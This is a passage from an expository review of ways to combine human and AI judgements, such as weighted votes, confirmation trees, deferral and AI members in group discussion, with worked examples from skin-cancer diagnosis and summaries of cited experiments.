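In the team of two doctors and the 85% AI, with independent errors, the AI's weight would be about 1.4 times each doctor's, compared with 1.6 times under the log-odds rule. Estimating the weights from past decisions also partly corrects for copies. If the hospital added a second copy of the AI, each copy's weight would fall to 1.03 times a doctor's, because the two copies are always right together. The two copies would still narrowly outvote the two doctors.

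Most physicians had seen too few cases to estimate individual weights, so all physicians shared a single weight, while each model had its own. The method therefore couldn't give an excellent physician more influence than a poor one. In most comparisons, groups using these weights beat groups using equal weights. Even with equal weights, groups that combined physicians and models generally beat individual physicians and individual models.

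Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models combined outperformed 85% of the physicians. Still, adding a single physician improved every model. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of those cases, compared with 51% of all cases. The cases the models missed were therefore harder than average for physicians too, but physicians and models often failed on different cases. Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models also improved the group.

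Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit for clinical practice. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their educational value, which probably left out many routine ones. The gain from adding physicians was also smallest for the best model. The models are now several generations old, so physicians would probably add less to current ones.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

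Many organisations have thousands of past judgements but few confirmed answers. If members err independently, the rates at which they agree reveal how accurate they are. In the simplest case, half of the moles are cancerous and each member is equally accurate on both kinds. If a is the share of cases on which members i and j agree, then

2a − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

In the medical example, the two doctors agree with each other on 62.5% of cases, and each agrees with the AI on 67.5%. The left-hand sides are 0.25 for the two doctors and 0.35 for each doctor with the AI. For the AI, 2p − 1 must be √(0.35 × 0.35/0.25) = 0.7, so its accuracy is 85%. The hospital can calculate this without biopsies, but it has to assume that the members do better than chance, because members who were wrong as often as these are right would agree at the same rates.

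Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, published a more general method, which they developed for errors in patient records. It allows for more than two answers and for error rates that depend on the true answer. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each member's votes with the provisional answers to estimate that member's error rates, and estimate how common each answer is.
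3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer in every case.
4. Estimate the error rates again, using the probabilities as the new provisional answers. A mole that has an 80% probability of being cancerous counts as 0.8 of a cancerous mole and 0.2 of a harmless one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure to find the best-fitting error rates. But the best fit can be badly wrong if members share errors. Suppose a team consists of one 75% doctor and two 85% models whose error correlation is 0.75. The models agree with each other on 93.6% of cases, and the doctor agrees with each of them on 67.5%. The same calculation now gives:

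| Member | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Correct weight if errors were independent | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 85% | 96.7% | 1.73 | 3.38 |
| Doctor | 75% | 68.7% | 1.10 | 0.79 |

The method wrongly treats the models' agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it counts the doctor's disagreements with them as errors. Adding more cases only makes the hospital more confident in the wrong figures. Independently checking even 50 of an AI's answers would show that something was wrong, since an AI with 96.7% accuracy would almost never get only 85% of them right.

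Shared errors can make the estimated probabilities wrong even when the error rates are correct. In a constructed example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, two of three models tend to vote alike and the third tends to vote differently. For one pattern of votes, a rule that used each model's true error rates but assumed independence gave a 96.8% probability to an answer whose real probability was 3.8%. The example is extreme because the two similar models are wrong more often than right.

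Their solution is to estimate, for each pair of members, how strongly the two tend to vote alike. In the most flexible version, this tendency can differ between cases where the true answer is "yes" and cases where it is "no". Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it on the votes of six language models, without using the correct answers to set the weights:

| Task | Equal votes | Weights that assume independence | Weights that allow for dependence |
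|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains required 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled cases per task, and even a panel of six has 15 pairs of members. The panels included no people. When Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's original method on the panel of nine models, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on one task, rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on another, and barely changed on the other two.

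### Updating the weights after each error

A new team has no record at all. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991) introduced a method for someone who believes that one member of a group is good but doesn't know which. Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, gives this version:

1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. Choose the answer with the larger total weight.
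3. When the correct answer becomes known, halve the weight of every member who was wrong.
4. Continue with the next case.

In the following run, two doctors, A and B, and an AI judge five cases:

| Case | Weights of A, B and the AI | Members who are wrong | Weight for wrong answer | Weight for right answer | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | A and B | 2 | 1 | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | A | 0.5 | 1.5 | Right |
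| 3 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | A and B | 0.75 | 1 | Right |
| 4 | 0.125, 0.25, 1 | AI | 1 | 0.375 | Wrong |
| 5 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | AI | 0.5 | 0.375 | Wrong |

By case 3, the AI can outvote both doctors. After its two errors, its weight is 0.25, and the doctors can outvote it again. The team has made three errors, one more than either doctor B or the AI.

If M is the number of mistakes the team makes, m the number its best member makes, and n the number of members, then

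M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n)

The proof uses the total weight, which starts at n. Whenever the team is wrong, members with at least half of the weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After M team mistakes, the total is at most n(3/4)ᴹ. It is also at least (1/2)ᵐ, the weight of the best member after m mistakes. Solving (1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ for M gives the bound.

The guarantee makes no assumption about independence, or even about stable accuracies. But it is weak. Over 800 cases, the 85% AI makes 120 errors, so the team is certain only to make no more than 293, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%. Charikar shows that a gentler, randomised version does better. The team follows one member, chosen at random with probability proportional to weight, and multiplies the weight of every mistaken member by β instead of 1/2. Its expected number of mistakes is then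 at most

(m ln(1/β) + ln n)/(1 − β)

With β = 0.9, this is 137 mistakes in 800 cases, or 83% accuracy.

Both guarantees compare the team only with its best member. In the long run, the algorithm also tends to give that member nearly all the weight. A doctor makes about 10 more errors than the AI in every 100 cases, so after 100 cases the AI's weight is typically about 1,000 times hers. The team then follows the AI and scores 85%, whereas it would score 88.1% with equal votes.

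*Online Mixture of Experts* tries to solve this problem. It points out that earlier methods of learning from feedback converge on the best single member, even when a vote would be more accurate. It proposes two alternatives that estimate accuracies as the answers come in. The first searches for the best committee with equal votes, starting with all members and removing those who make it less accurate. If errors are independent, the best committee always consists of the most accurate members, so the search only needs to find the right size. The second learns a weight for each member. The paper proves that the team's total extra loss, compared with a team that knew the accuracies from the start, grows more slowly than the number of cases, so the average extra loss per case shrinks towards zero. Its tests used language models as members.

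All of these methods need the correct answer soon after each decision. That is realistic for share prices or sales forecasts, but often not for diagnoses.

### Weights that depend on the case

A dermatologist may be better than an AI at diagnosing rashes and worse at diagnosing moles, and a single weight can't reflect both. *Learning to Collaborate* (Jie, 2025) describes a system that sets new weights for every case. Each person or AI has a "capability vector", a list of numbers that the system learns from past decisions. A neural network takes all the members' vectors and a numerical description of the case, and produces a weight for each member. The system then multiplies each member's scores for the possible answers by that member's weight, and adds up the weighted scores for each answer. Training adjusts both the network and the vectors to reduce errors in the final decisions.

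The network can weight the votes without solving the case itself. In Jie's example, it only needs to recognise whether a picture shows a plant or an animal to give more weight to the botanist or the zoologist. Jie reports better results than existing methods on image classification and hate speech detection.

Using separate weights for each kind of case makes the sampling problem worse, because each weight is estimated from fewer past decisions. A hospital with 500 scored cases in ten categories has about 50 per category, so the 95% range for the weight of an 85% accurate AI is again 0.96 to 2.51. Shrinking each category's weight towards the member's overall weight is a sensible compromise. Topic-specific weights produced large gains in Abels and Lenaerts's experiment with news headlines, which suggests that they can be worth the effort if members have different strengths.

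### When past results no longer apply

A long record is useful only if future cases and team members resemble past ones. After a company updates its AI, the existing record describes the old version. If the old version was 95% accurate and the new one is 85% accurate, a team that still lets the AI overrule both doctors is about three percentage points less accurate than it would be with equal votes.

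The weighted majority algorithm adapts slowly to such a change. If the AI has built up 1,000 times the weight of each doctor, it has to make about nine more errors than they do before they can outvote it. Using only the most recent 50 cases would speed this up but increase sampling error.

Unlike a doctor, an AI can redo hundreds of old cases in a few hours, so the hospital can test a new version before using it. The test cases must not have been in the new version's training data, or its score will be too high. Zöller and colleagues restrict access to their cases partly for this reason.

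The difficulty of the cases can change as well. In the earlier example of an AI with calibrated confidence, the AI was 97% accurate on most cases and 60% accurate on the uncertain ones, for an average of 85%. If the hospital asks for a doctor's vote only on the uncertain cases, the AI's weight there should be 0.41. With a weight of 1.73, based on its average accuracy, the AI could overrule the doctor on the cases where she is right more often than it is.

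Records can also be misleading because some outcomes never come to light. A bank learns whether people repay loans only if it lends to them, and a firm sees the performance only of the applicants it hires. In medicine, suppose a hospital takes a biopsy only when the AI votes "cancer". The AI flags 75% of cancerous moles and clears 95% of harmless ones, and 400 of 800 moles are cancerous:

| AI's vote | Right | Wrong | Does the hospital learn the answer? |
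|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancer" | 300 | 20 | Yes |
| "Harmless" | 380 | 100 | No |

The AI's true accuracy is 85%, but the hospital sees 300 right answers out of 320, or 94%. From this it would calculate a weight of 2.71 and let the AI overrule both doctors, although the AI misses a quarter of all cancers. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

To correct the estimate, the hospital has to find out what happened to some of the moles that the AI cleared. It could follow up a random tenth of them and count each one ten times. Of 48 moles followed up, about 10 would be cancerous, and the estimate would return to about 85%. The follow-up would also find some of the cancers that the AI missed.

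## Deciding in sequence: tie-breakers, double approval and deferral

If two doctors and an AI all vote on 800 moles, the doctors have to make 1,600 readings. Many of these are unnecessary, because once two of the three members agree, the remaining vote can't change the majority. The confirmation tree of Berger and colleagues saves those readings:

1. A doctor and the AI judge the mole separately.
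2. If they agree, their answer is the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second doctor judges the mole, and her answer is the decision.

If p is each doctor's accuracy, q is the AI's and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

pq + p²(1 − q) + (1 − p)qp

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree and the second doctor sides with whichever is right.

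In the medical example, the first doctor and the AI agree on 540 cases and are right on 510 of them. The second doctor judges the other 260 and gets 195 right. The total is 705, the same as for an equal vote of two doctors and the AI. The two procedures always give the same answer, however strongly the members' errors correlate, because the second doctor turns one side of the disagreement into a majority. Only the number of readings differs:

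| Procedure | Accuracy | Doctors consulted per case |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 75.0% | 1 |
| Majority of three doctors, the third judging only if the others disagree | 84.4% | 2.38 |
| Equal vote of two doctors and the AI | 88.1% | 2 |
| Confirmation tree | 88.1% | 1.33 |
| AI alone | 85.0% | 0 |

### How the tree compares with people and with the AI

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six published datasets: two on skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasts, one on deepfake videos and one on whether defendants would be rearrested. They paired people who had judged the same case, added an AI's answer, and worked out what the tree would have decided. No one used the tree to make real decisions, so the tests only show how well it combines existing judgements.

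In all six datasets, the tree was more accurate than a majority of three people but less accurate than the AI alone. Its gain over three people ranged from 2.3 percentage points for rearrests to 10.4 points for one of the skin cancer sets, and it needed 28–44% fewer human judgements. It was also more accurate than majorities of 15 people.

Shared errors help to explain both results. Berger and colleagues measured overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two members agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. In five datasets, people agreed more with one another than with the AI. To model this, Berger and colleagues let one member copy another's answer with a certain probability and judge independently otherwise. For two equally accurate doctors, that probability equals both kappa and the error correlation. If the AI errs independently, the medical example changes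 as follows:

| Chance that a doctor copies the first doctor | Majority of three doctors | Confirmation tree | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.4% | 88.1% | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 79.6% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 77.3% | 81.6% | 85.0% |

As the doctors' errors overlap more, the tree still beats the human majority but does worse than the AI. In the model, the tree can beat both the human majority and the AI only if the AI is about as accurate as the people and its decisions don't overlap much with theirs. If people's decisions overlap strongly with each other but not with the AI's, the tree can beat both even when the AI is slightly less accurate than the people. If people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the tree can't beat both at any level of accuracy.

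Accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify the tree when the AI is clearly better than people. Even with independent errors, the 1,060 readings in the medical example produce only 25 more right answers than the AI alone, or one for every 42 readings. Berger and colleagues give other reasons for using it. At least one person has endorsed every decision, which matters where law or professional rules require human oversight, and AI systems can fail in unexpected ways. In some fields, the realistic alternative to the tree is a second person rather than the AI alone. European guidelines, for example, recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently.

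Compared with a single doctor, the tree gives 105 more right answers but requires 260 extra readings. Berger and colleagues recommend it over one person if the errors it prevents cost more than the extra readings, and over a small human panel if the AI is at least as good as the average person. Human endorsement doesn't catch every error, because on 30 of the 800 cases the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake and the tree doesn't call for another reading.

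### Tie-breaking or advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the assistant structure on ten datasets, using more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points in the pooled data. It also used more labour, because it needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, whereas the assistant structure needs only one person per case.

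The difference arises from disagreements. An advised person has to decide whether to abandon her own answer, while a tie-breaker has none to defend. In the earlier formula, a is the chance of siding with the AI when it is right and b is the chance of siding with it when it is wrong:

| Who settles the disagreement | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| The person who disagreed with the advice | 34% | 20% |
| A tie-breaker | 71% | 53% |

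Advised people rejected wrong advice more often, but mainly because they rejected most advice. The tie-breakers' 53% is another sign that people and the AI tend to make the same errors. A tie-breaker who was right 75% of the time, independently of the AI, would side with the AI in only 25% of the disagreements where it was wrong.

With the measured rates, an advised doctor in the medical example would get 640 of the 800 cases right and the tree would get 673 (84%), again just below the AI's 85%. But a doctor who judges advice better (a = 0.9, b = 0.4) would get 717 right, more than the tree does even with independent errors. A hospital with such doctors would do better to keep the assistant structure.

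The tree is also more accurate than advice only if the AI is right often enough. Across the ten datasets, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the tree would be more accurate overall with any AI that was right in more than about 53% of cases, and the AI systems in the study were right in 77%.

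Explanations from the AI didn't change the general result. The tree beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, roughly matched it in two and did worse in three. All three losses came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time, too close to guessing to be useful tie-breakers.

The choice of tie-breaker matters for the same reason. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people gained 5.6 to 17 points over AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties, and lost 1 to 3.3 points when a weak performer did. Suppose a hospital has one doctor who is right 75% of the time and a senior doctor who is right 90% of the time. If their errors and the AI's are independent, the tree is right on 93% of cases whichever doctor goes first. But having the senior doctor break the ties instead of going first reduces the number of moles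 she reads from 800 to 260.

In these datasets, the people whose answers broke the ties didn't know that anyone had disagreed. A doctor who receives only contested cases will know they are contested, and may approach them differently. A hospital can reduce this effect by mixing in some cases on which the first doctor and the AI agreed.

### Requiring one approval or two

So far, the tree has treated missed cancers and false alarms alike. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure affects how often it rejects good projects and how often it accepts bad ones, when the people evaluating them make both mistakes. They compared two extremes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every evaluator approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough.

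For moles, "approval" means a verdict of "cancer". Suppose 100 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, each member is equally accurate on both kinds of mole, and all errors are independent:

| Rule for answering "cancer" | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor decides | 25 | 225 |
| AI decides | 15 | 135 |
| Two doctors must both say "cancer" | 44 | 56 |
| Either of two doctors is enough | 6 | 394 |
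| Doctor and AI must both say "cancer" | 36 | 34 |
| Doctor or AI is enough | 4 | 326 |
| Confirmation tree | 12 | 107 |

If the two members read each case separately, double approval reduces false alarms because both have to make the same mistake to raise one. It misses more cancers because either member can block a correct verdict. Accepting a single approval has the opposite effects. Replacing one of the two doctors with the AI reduces both kinds of error under either rule, because the AI is more accurate.

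The best rule depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Moving from double approval by the doctor and the AI to the tree prevents about 24 missed cancers but adds 73 false alarms, or three for each cancer. Moving from the tree to a single approval prevents another eight missed cancers but adds 219 false alarms, or 27 for each cancer. Of these three rules, double approval is best if a missed cancer is less than 3 times as bad as a false alarm, the tree if it is 3 to 27 times as bad, and a single approval if it is more than 27 times as bad.

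Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which a set number of members must approve, and counted the cost of evaluating each project. Berger and colleagues point out that the confirmation tree can move between the two extremes without changing who takes part. Many AI models give a probability, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which this counts as a vote for "cancer":

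- At a threshold of 0, the AI always votes "cancer". The tree then answers "harmless" only if both doctors do, which makes it a polyarchy of two doctors.
- At a threshold of 1, the AI practically always votes "harmless". The tree then answers "cancer" only if both doctors do, which makes it a hierarchy.

Between these extremes, the AI's vote matters only when the doctors disagree. If m is the share of cancers the AI misses, the tree in the medical example misses a share of

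0.0625 + 0.375m

Replacing m with the AI's false-alarm rate in the same formula gives the tree's false-alarm rate. With a cautious AI that misses 5% of cancers and raises false alarms on 25% of harmless moles, the tree misses 8 cancers instead of 12 but raises 141 false alarms instead of 107. No matter how the hospital sets the AI, the tree misses at least 6.25% of cancers, because two doctors who are both wrong always outvote it.

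A human majority doesn't offer this choice, because nobody can set a doctor's threshold so precisely. In each of the six datasets, Berger and colleagues found at least one AI threshold at which the tree had both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the human majority.

If a doctor and an AI give the same answer, double approval, single approval and the tree all accept it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls this condition "Agreement" and uses it to define a family of combination rules. In the medical example, every rule in the family is right in the 510 cases where the doctor and the AI are both right, and wrong in the 30 where they share an error. The rules differ only in how they settle the 260 disagreements, so the accuracy of any of them must lie between 64% and 96%.

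### Deferral by confidence

Deferral also belongs to this family. It sends a case from the AI to a person, usually when the AI's confidence is below a threshold, and the person's answer then counts. The change in accuracy compared with the AI alone is

share of cases deferred × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

With deferral, the person's accuracy matters only on the cases the AI hands over. In the earlier example of an AI with calibrated confidence, the team reached 90% accuracy when a doctor decided the 32% of cases on which the AI was unsure. This took 256 readings, whereas the tree took 1,060 and reached 88.1%. But nobody checks the AI's confident answers, about 16 of which are wrong. Deferral also fails if the confidence scores are uninformative, a problem the tree avoids because it doesn't use them.

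Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested deferral on 1,918 sentences from an AI's answers, which people and an AI fact-checker rated as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker, which could search the web, rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with the most common one. When this was 62% or less, the majority rating of several people replaced the AI's:

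| Sentences | AI | People's majority | With deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| The 280 deferred | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the sentences the AI was unsure about. Jain and colleagues chose one of the thresholds that performed best on the same sentences, which probably makes the gain look slightly too large, but a range of thresholds below 74% also improved on the AI.

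The team's accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI helped raters with the deferred sentences by showing them only search results and quotations. When it also showed its verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The search results and quotations stopped helping as the raters gained practice, and help that steered them more strongly towards an answer became harmful. Help that works for new doctors may likewise no longer work a year later.

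Deferral achieved far less in a broader test. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected questions on specialist knowledge, long texts, factual claims and deception. On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, was right on 68.9%, a majority vote of several laypeople on 49.9%, and the best deferral rule on 69.3%. Gains across all the variants were between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. Xu and colleagues calculate that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a 0.4-point effect, so the results are compatible with no gain.

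One reason is that people could correct few of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect deferral would have reached about 78% accuracy. The other reason is that the AI's confidence didn't identify those questions. On the deception tasks, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. So the rules that worked best on earlier questions left 93–99% of decisions to the AI.

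Xu and colleagues also looked at 122 questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of them and people on only 28.4%, so sending them all to people would have made the results worse. An AI's low confidence can mean that a question is hard for people too. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the AI would have been right on 53.3%.

In "top-two assistance", people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI's own accuracy was 37.7%, a difference of less than one right answer on 122 questions. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Participants tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

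Another method split each question into about nine smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy on some tasks that divide naturally, such as questions about a long text, but not on detecting deception. The AI had divided the deception cases by conversation topic, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

The participants weren't experts, and specialists might correct more of the AI's errors on specialist questions. A hospital should therefore test its own doctors on the cases it plans to defer.

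### Panels of doctors with the same adviser

A hospital can also combine the two basic structures by letting several doctors consult an AI and then counting only the doctors' votes. Gu, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), using an image-recognition model that predates current AI. Pathologists and trainees searched 48 images of brain tumours for dividing cells, first alone and then, several months later, with the AI's suggestions. The researchers formed random groups from the 29 participants who had used the AI and kept every cell that more than half of a group had marked. The group members never met or discussed a case.

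Precision is the share of marked cells that really were dividing, and recall is the share of dividing cells that someone marked:

| Who decides | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor with AI | 0.824 | 0.817 |
| Three doctors with AI | 0.902 | 0.843 |
| Nine doctors with AI | 0.934 | 0.850 |
| AI alone | 0.961 | 0.841 |

Three doctors had better precision and recall than one, but neither gain was statistically significant. The gain in precision was significant with five or more doctors, but the gain in recall never was. Voting helped because the AI's false suggestions usually misled some doctors but seldom a majority. Nine doctors still had lower precision than the AI alone, though their recall was slightly better.

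A vote can't remove an error that the adviser passes on to most of the panel. Spiro regards AI-assisted forecasting as a new kind of social influence, because many people privately consult a single, authoritative source that is always available. The medical example shows the effect on a panel of three. The following figures assume that the doctors' errors are independent apart from the advice:

| How each doctor treats contrary advice | One doctor | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent |
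|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Follows it at the rates Berger and colleagues measured (a = 0.34, b = 0.2) | 80.0% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 80.0% | 86.1% | 89.6% |
| Follows it more often when it is right (a = 0.9, b = 0.4) | 89.6% | 91.2% | 97.0% |
| Always follows it | 85.0% | 85.0% | 93.9% |

In the second and third rows, individual doctors are equally accurate, but those who follow the AI more often share more of its errors, so voting helps them less. If all three always follow the AI, the panel always gives the AI's answer. Unless doctors are good at judging the AI's advice, it is better to collect their votes before they see it and count the AI's vote separately. Three unaided doctors and the AI, with log-odds weights, are right on 90.0% of cases.

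Advice can also reduce the overlap between doctors' errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people without AI shared many mistakes. They were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% as committees, but committees would have reached 75.6% if their members' errors had been independent. With AI help during diagnosis, a score for shared errors fell from 47.1 to 25.7, and voting raised accuracy by more than it did without AI. An adviser that avoids the mistakes people tend to share can remove more overlap than its own errors add. Committees with AI help were still less accurate than they would have been with independent errors, so a hospital needs to measure the overlap with and without advice before deciding when to show the AI's answer.

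### Who decides first and last

If members hear one another's answers, the order in which they speak can change the decision. Suppose the two doctors and the AI answer yes or no aloud in turn, and the last answer is the decision. Everyone knows how accurate the others are, and each gives the answer most likely to be right.

The AI's odds of being right are 5.67 to 1, and each doctor's are 3 to 1. If the AI speaks first, a doctor whose own reading contradicts it therefore repeats its answer. The second doctor knows this, learns nothing from the first doctor's agreement, and does the same. All three answers are identical, so the team is right only when the AI is, in 85% of cases.

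If the AI speaks last, the first doctor reports her own reading. The second doctor's reading is as reliable as the first's, so she has no reason to abandon it if they differ. The AI follows the doctors if they agree and otherwise gives its own answer. The team is then right in 88.1% of cases. The members are the same and perfectly rational in either order, but when the doctors speak after the AI, their answers no longer reveal what they saw.

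Real readings vary in strength, and a doctor who sees an unmistakable tumour may contradict everyone before her. *Beliefs in Decision-Making Cascades* models a team in which each member has a noisy private signal and sees all earlier decisions, and the last member's decision is final. The most recent decision influences the last member much more than earlier ones do, because the member who made it had already considered the earlier ones. If four members say "harmless" and the fifth says "cancer", the sixth should take the fifth seriously, since only strong evidence would justify contradicting the first four.

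In the model, each member also assumes that the others' signals are as noisy as her own. If the hospital replaces the AI with a more accurate one, a doctor who decides after it will give its verdict no extra weight. The team benefits from the AI's better answers, but less than it would if she knew about the improvement.

Surprisingly, the model also shows that the final decision can be more accurate if members start with slightly wrong beliefs about how common each answer is. In one example with two members, the true probability of one answer is 30%, but the team decides best when the first member believes it is 38% and the last believes it is 23%. These beliefs make the first member readier to report an unlikely finding and the last more sceptical. However, the error rate falls only from 22.1% to 21.9%, so a hospital has little reason to mislead anyone about how common a disease is.

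Order matters differently when the task is to develop a solution rather than give a verdict. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) simulates a person and an AI searching for solutions one after the other. When a strong human went first and the AI built on her work, the results were better on average than the best results with the AI first. An AI that went first produced over 3.5 times as many intermediate solutions as the person used. Putting the AI second helped more when the person's starting point was better. An analyst who specifies exactly which statistical model to fit can therefore gain more from an AI that refines her specification than from one that offers a long list of analyses.

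## Experiments with an AI member in group discussion

The voting formulas treat each member's opinion as fixed. But members who talk before they vote change one another's opinions, which can make the team's decision better or worse than if they had voted without talking.

When members know different things, discussion can correct errors that no vote can. Suppose a mole is as likely to be cancerous as harmless before anyone examines it. Two doctors and an AI all know a scan result that multiplies the odds of cancer by 4. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, which divides the odds by 3. Alone, each member arrives at odds of 4/3, a probability of 57%, and votes "cancer". If the facts are independent evidence, pooling them gives odds of 4/27, a probability of 13%. The unanimous vote is probably wrong, and changing the weights can't correct it because nobody voted "harmless".

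But members may also drop a correct answer to agree with the others. In the medical example, with independent errors, two doctors and the 85% AI split two to one on 410 of the 800 cases. The majority is right on about 322 of these and the lone member on about 88. Discussion therefore improves on the vote only if a lone member who is right is more than 3.7 times as likely to persuade the others as one who is wrong.

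### Facts that members keep to themselves

Psychologists call a task like the one with the pooled facts a hidden profile. Each member's own information favours one option, but the complete information favours another. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) draws on a theory that gives three reasons why groups fail at such tasks. Members argue from the preferences they arrived with, spend their time on facts everyone already knows, and rely more on information that others confirm.

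Zercher and colleagues gave 215 people in 81 teams a hidden profile task, in which each person had only part of the information. Some teams also had an AI member based on ChatGPT, which had either all of the information or only part of it. Teams with the fully informed AI made more accurate decisions than the all-human teams, but teams with the partly informed AI did not. Members of the latter teams mistrusted the AI, approached it critically and made poor use of what it told them.

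A fully informed AI already has all the facts, so its teammates only have to recognise that it is a good source. A partly informed AI is closer to most real work, where neither the AI nor the doctor can tell in advance what the other is missing. The experiment was exploratory, so its proposed explanations for the difference need further testing.

An AI can also draw facts out of people instead of supplying them. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Each group had ten minutes to discuss the choice by text chat. With one point for every favourable fact and minus one for every unfavourable fact, the cities scored as follows:

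| Information | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| What each member saw | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Every member therefore started out favouring Myloria, although Eldoron was the best choice. Some groups had a facilitator, either a sixth person or GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The facilitators knew none of the facts and had to get everyone to share information and keep track of the pros and cons.

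| Help | Groups in which everyone shared a fact | Groups that chose Eldoron | Groups that would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| A written reminder to share | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. One reason may be that 68% of the AI's messages addressed a member directly, compared with 25% of the human facilitators' messages. But these groups did not make better choices, and the differences in the third column could be due to chance.

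As the last column shows, 60% of the groups without any help mentioned enough facts to find the best city, but only about half that many chose it. Alsobay and colleagues found that groups gave more weight to facts about Myloria, the city they had favoured from the start. Listing the facts and adding up the points would have helped groups far more than the AI's prompting did. In real decisions, facts rarely count equally, but a hospital could still agree on a scoring sheet before a discussion and fill it in as facts emerge.

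### An AI with an equal vote

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, ran an early experiment with an AI that could both argue and vote. Twenty English teachers from China formed ten committees, each with two teachers and an AI, and ranked three student essays. The committees followed four steps:

1. Each member had 15 minutes to read and rank the essays alone.
2. In random order, each member presented a ranking and the reasons for it.
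3. The members questioned one another for up to 15 minutes.
4. Each member submitted a final ranking separately, and the majority decided each place.

A neural network produced the AI's scores and explanations, while a hidden human operator, working within strict rules, decided when the AI asked and answered questions. In pilot tests, participants found the AI aggressive, as if it were reading out the official answer. Zheng and colleagues then gave it a more tentative tone when the network's confidence in a score was low.

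The teachers thought the AI made the decision more objective and fair, but it played a secondary role. It couldn't take in their arguments or follow the discussion, and the teachers disagreed about whether an AI should have an equal vote. The experiment relied on interviews and observation, so it doesn't show whether the AI improved the rankings. The technical limits are also out of date, since Johnson and colleagues' agent follows spoken discussion without an operator.

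The AI's rigidity had one advantage for voting. A member that ignores the discussion can't adopt the others' mistakes, so its final vote is as independent as its first. However, it also ignores any new facts the others raise.

In Zheng's committees, the two teachers could always outvote the AI. Hu and colleagues instead had one person design a bridge with two AI teammates, all with equal votes. The researchers varied how good the AI systems were and whether they agreed with the person or outvoted them. People who lost a vote showed no strong negative emotions if the design benefited. Their self-confidence did not reliably reflect whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own, so they apparently learned little about their own ability from being outvoted.

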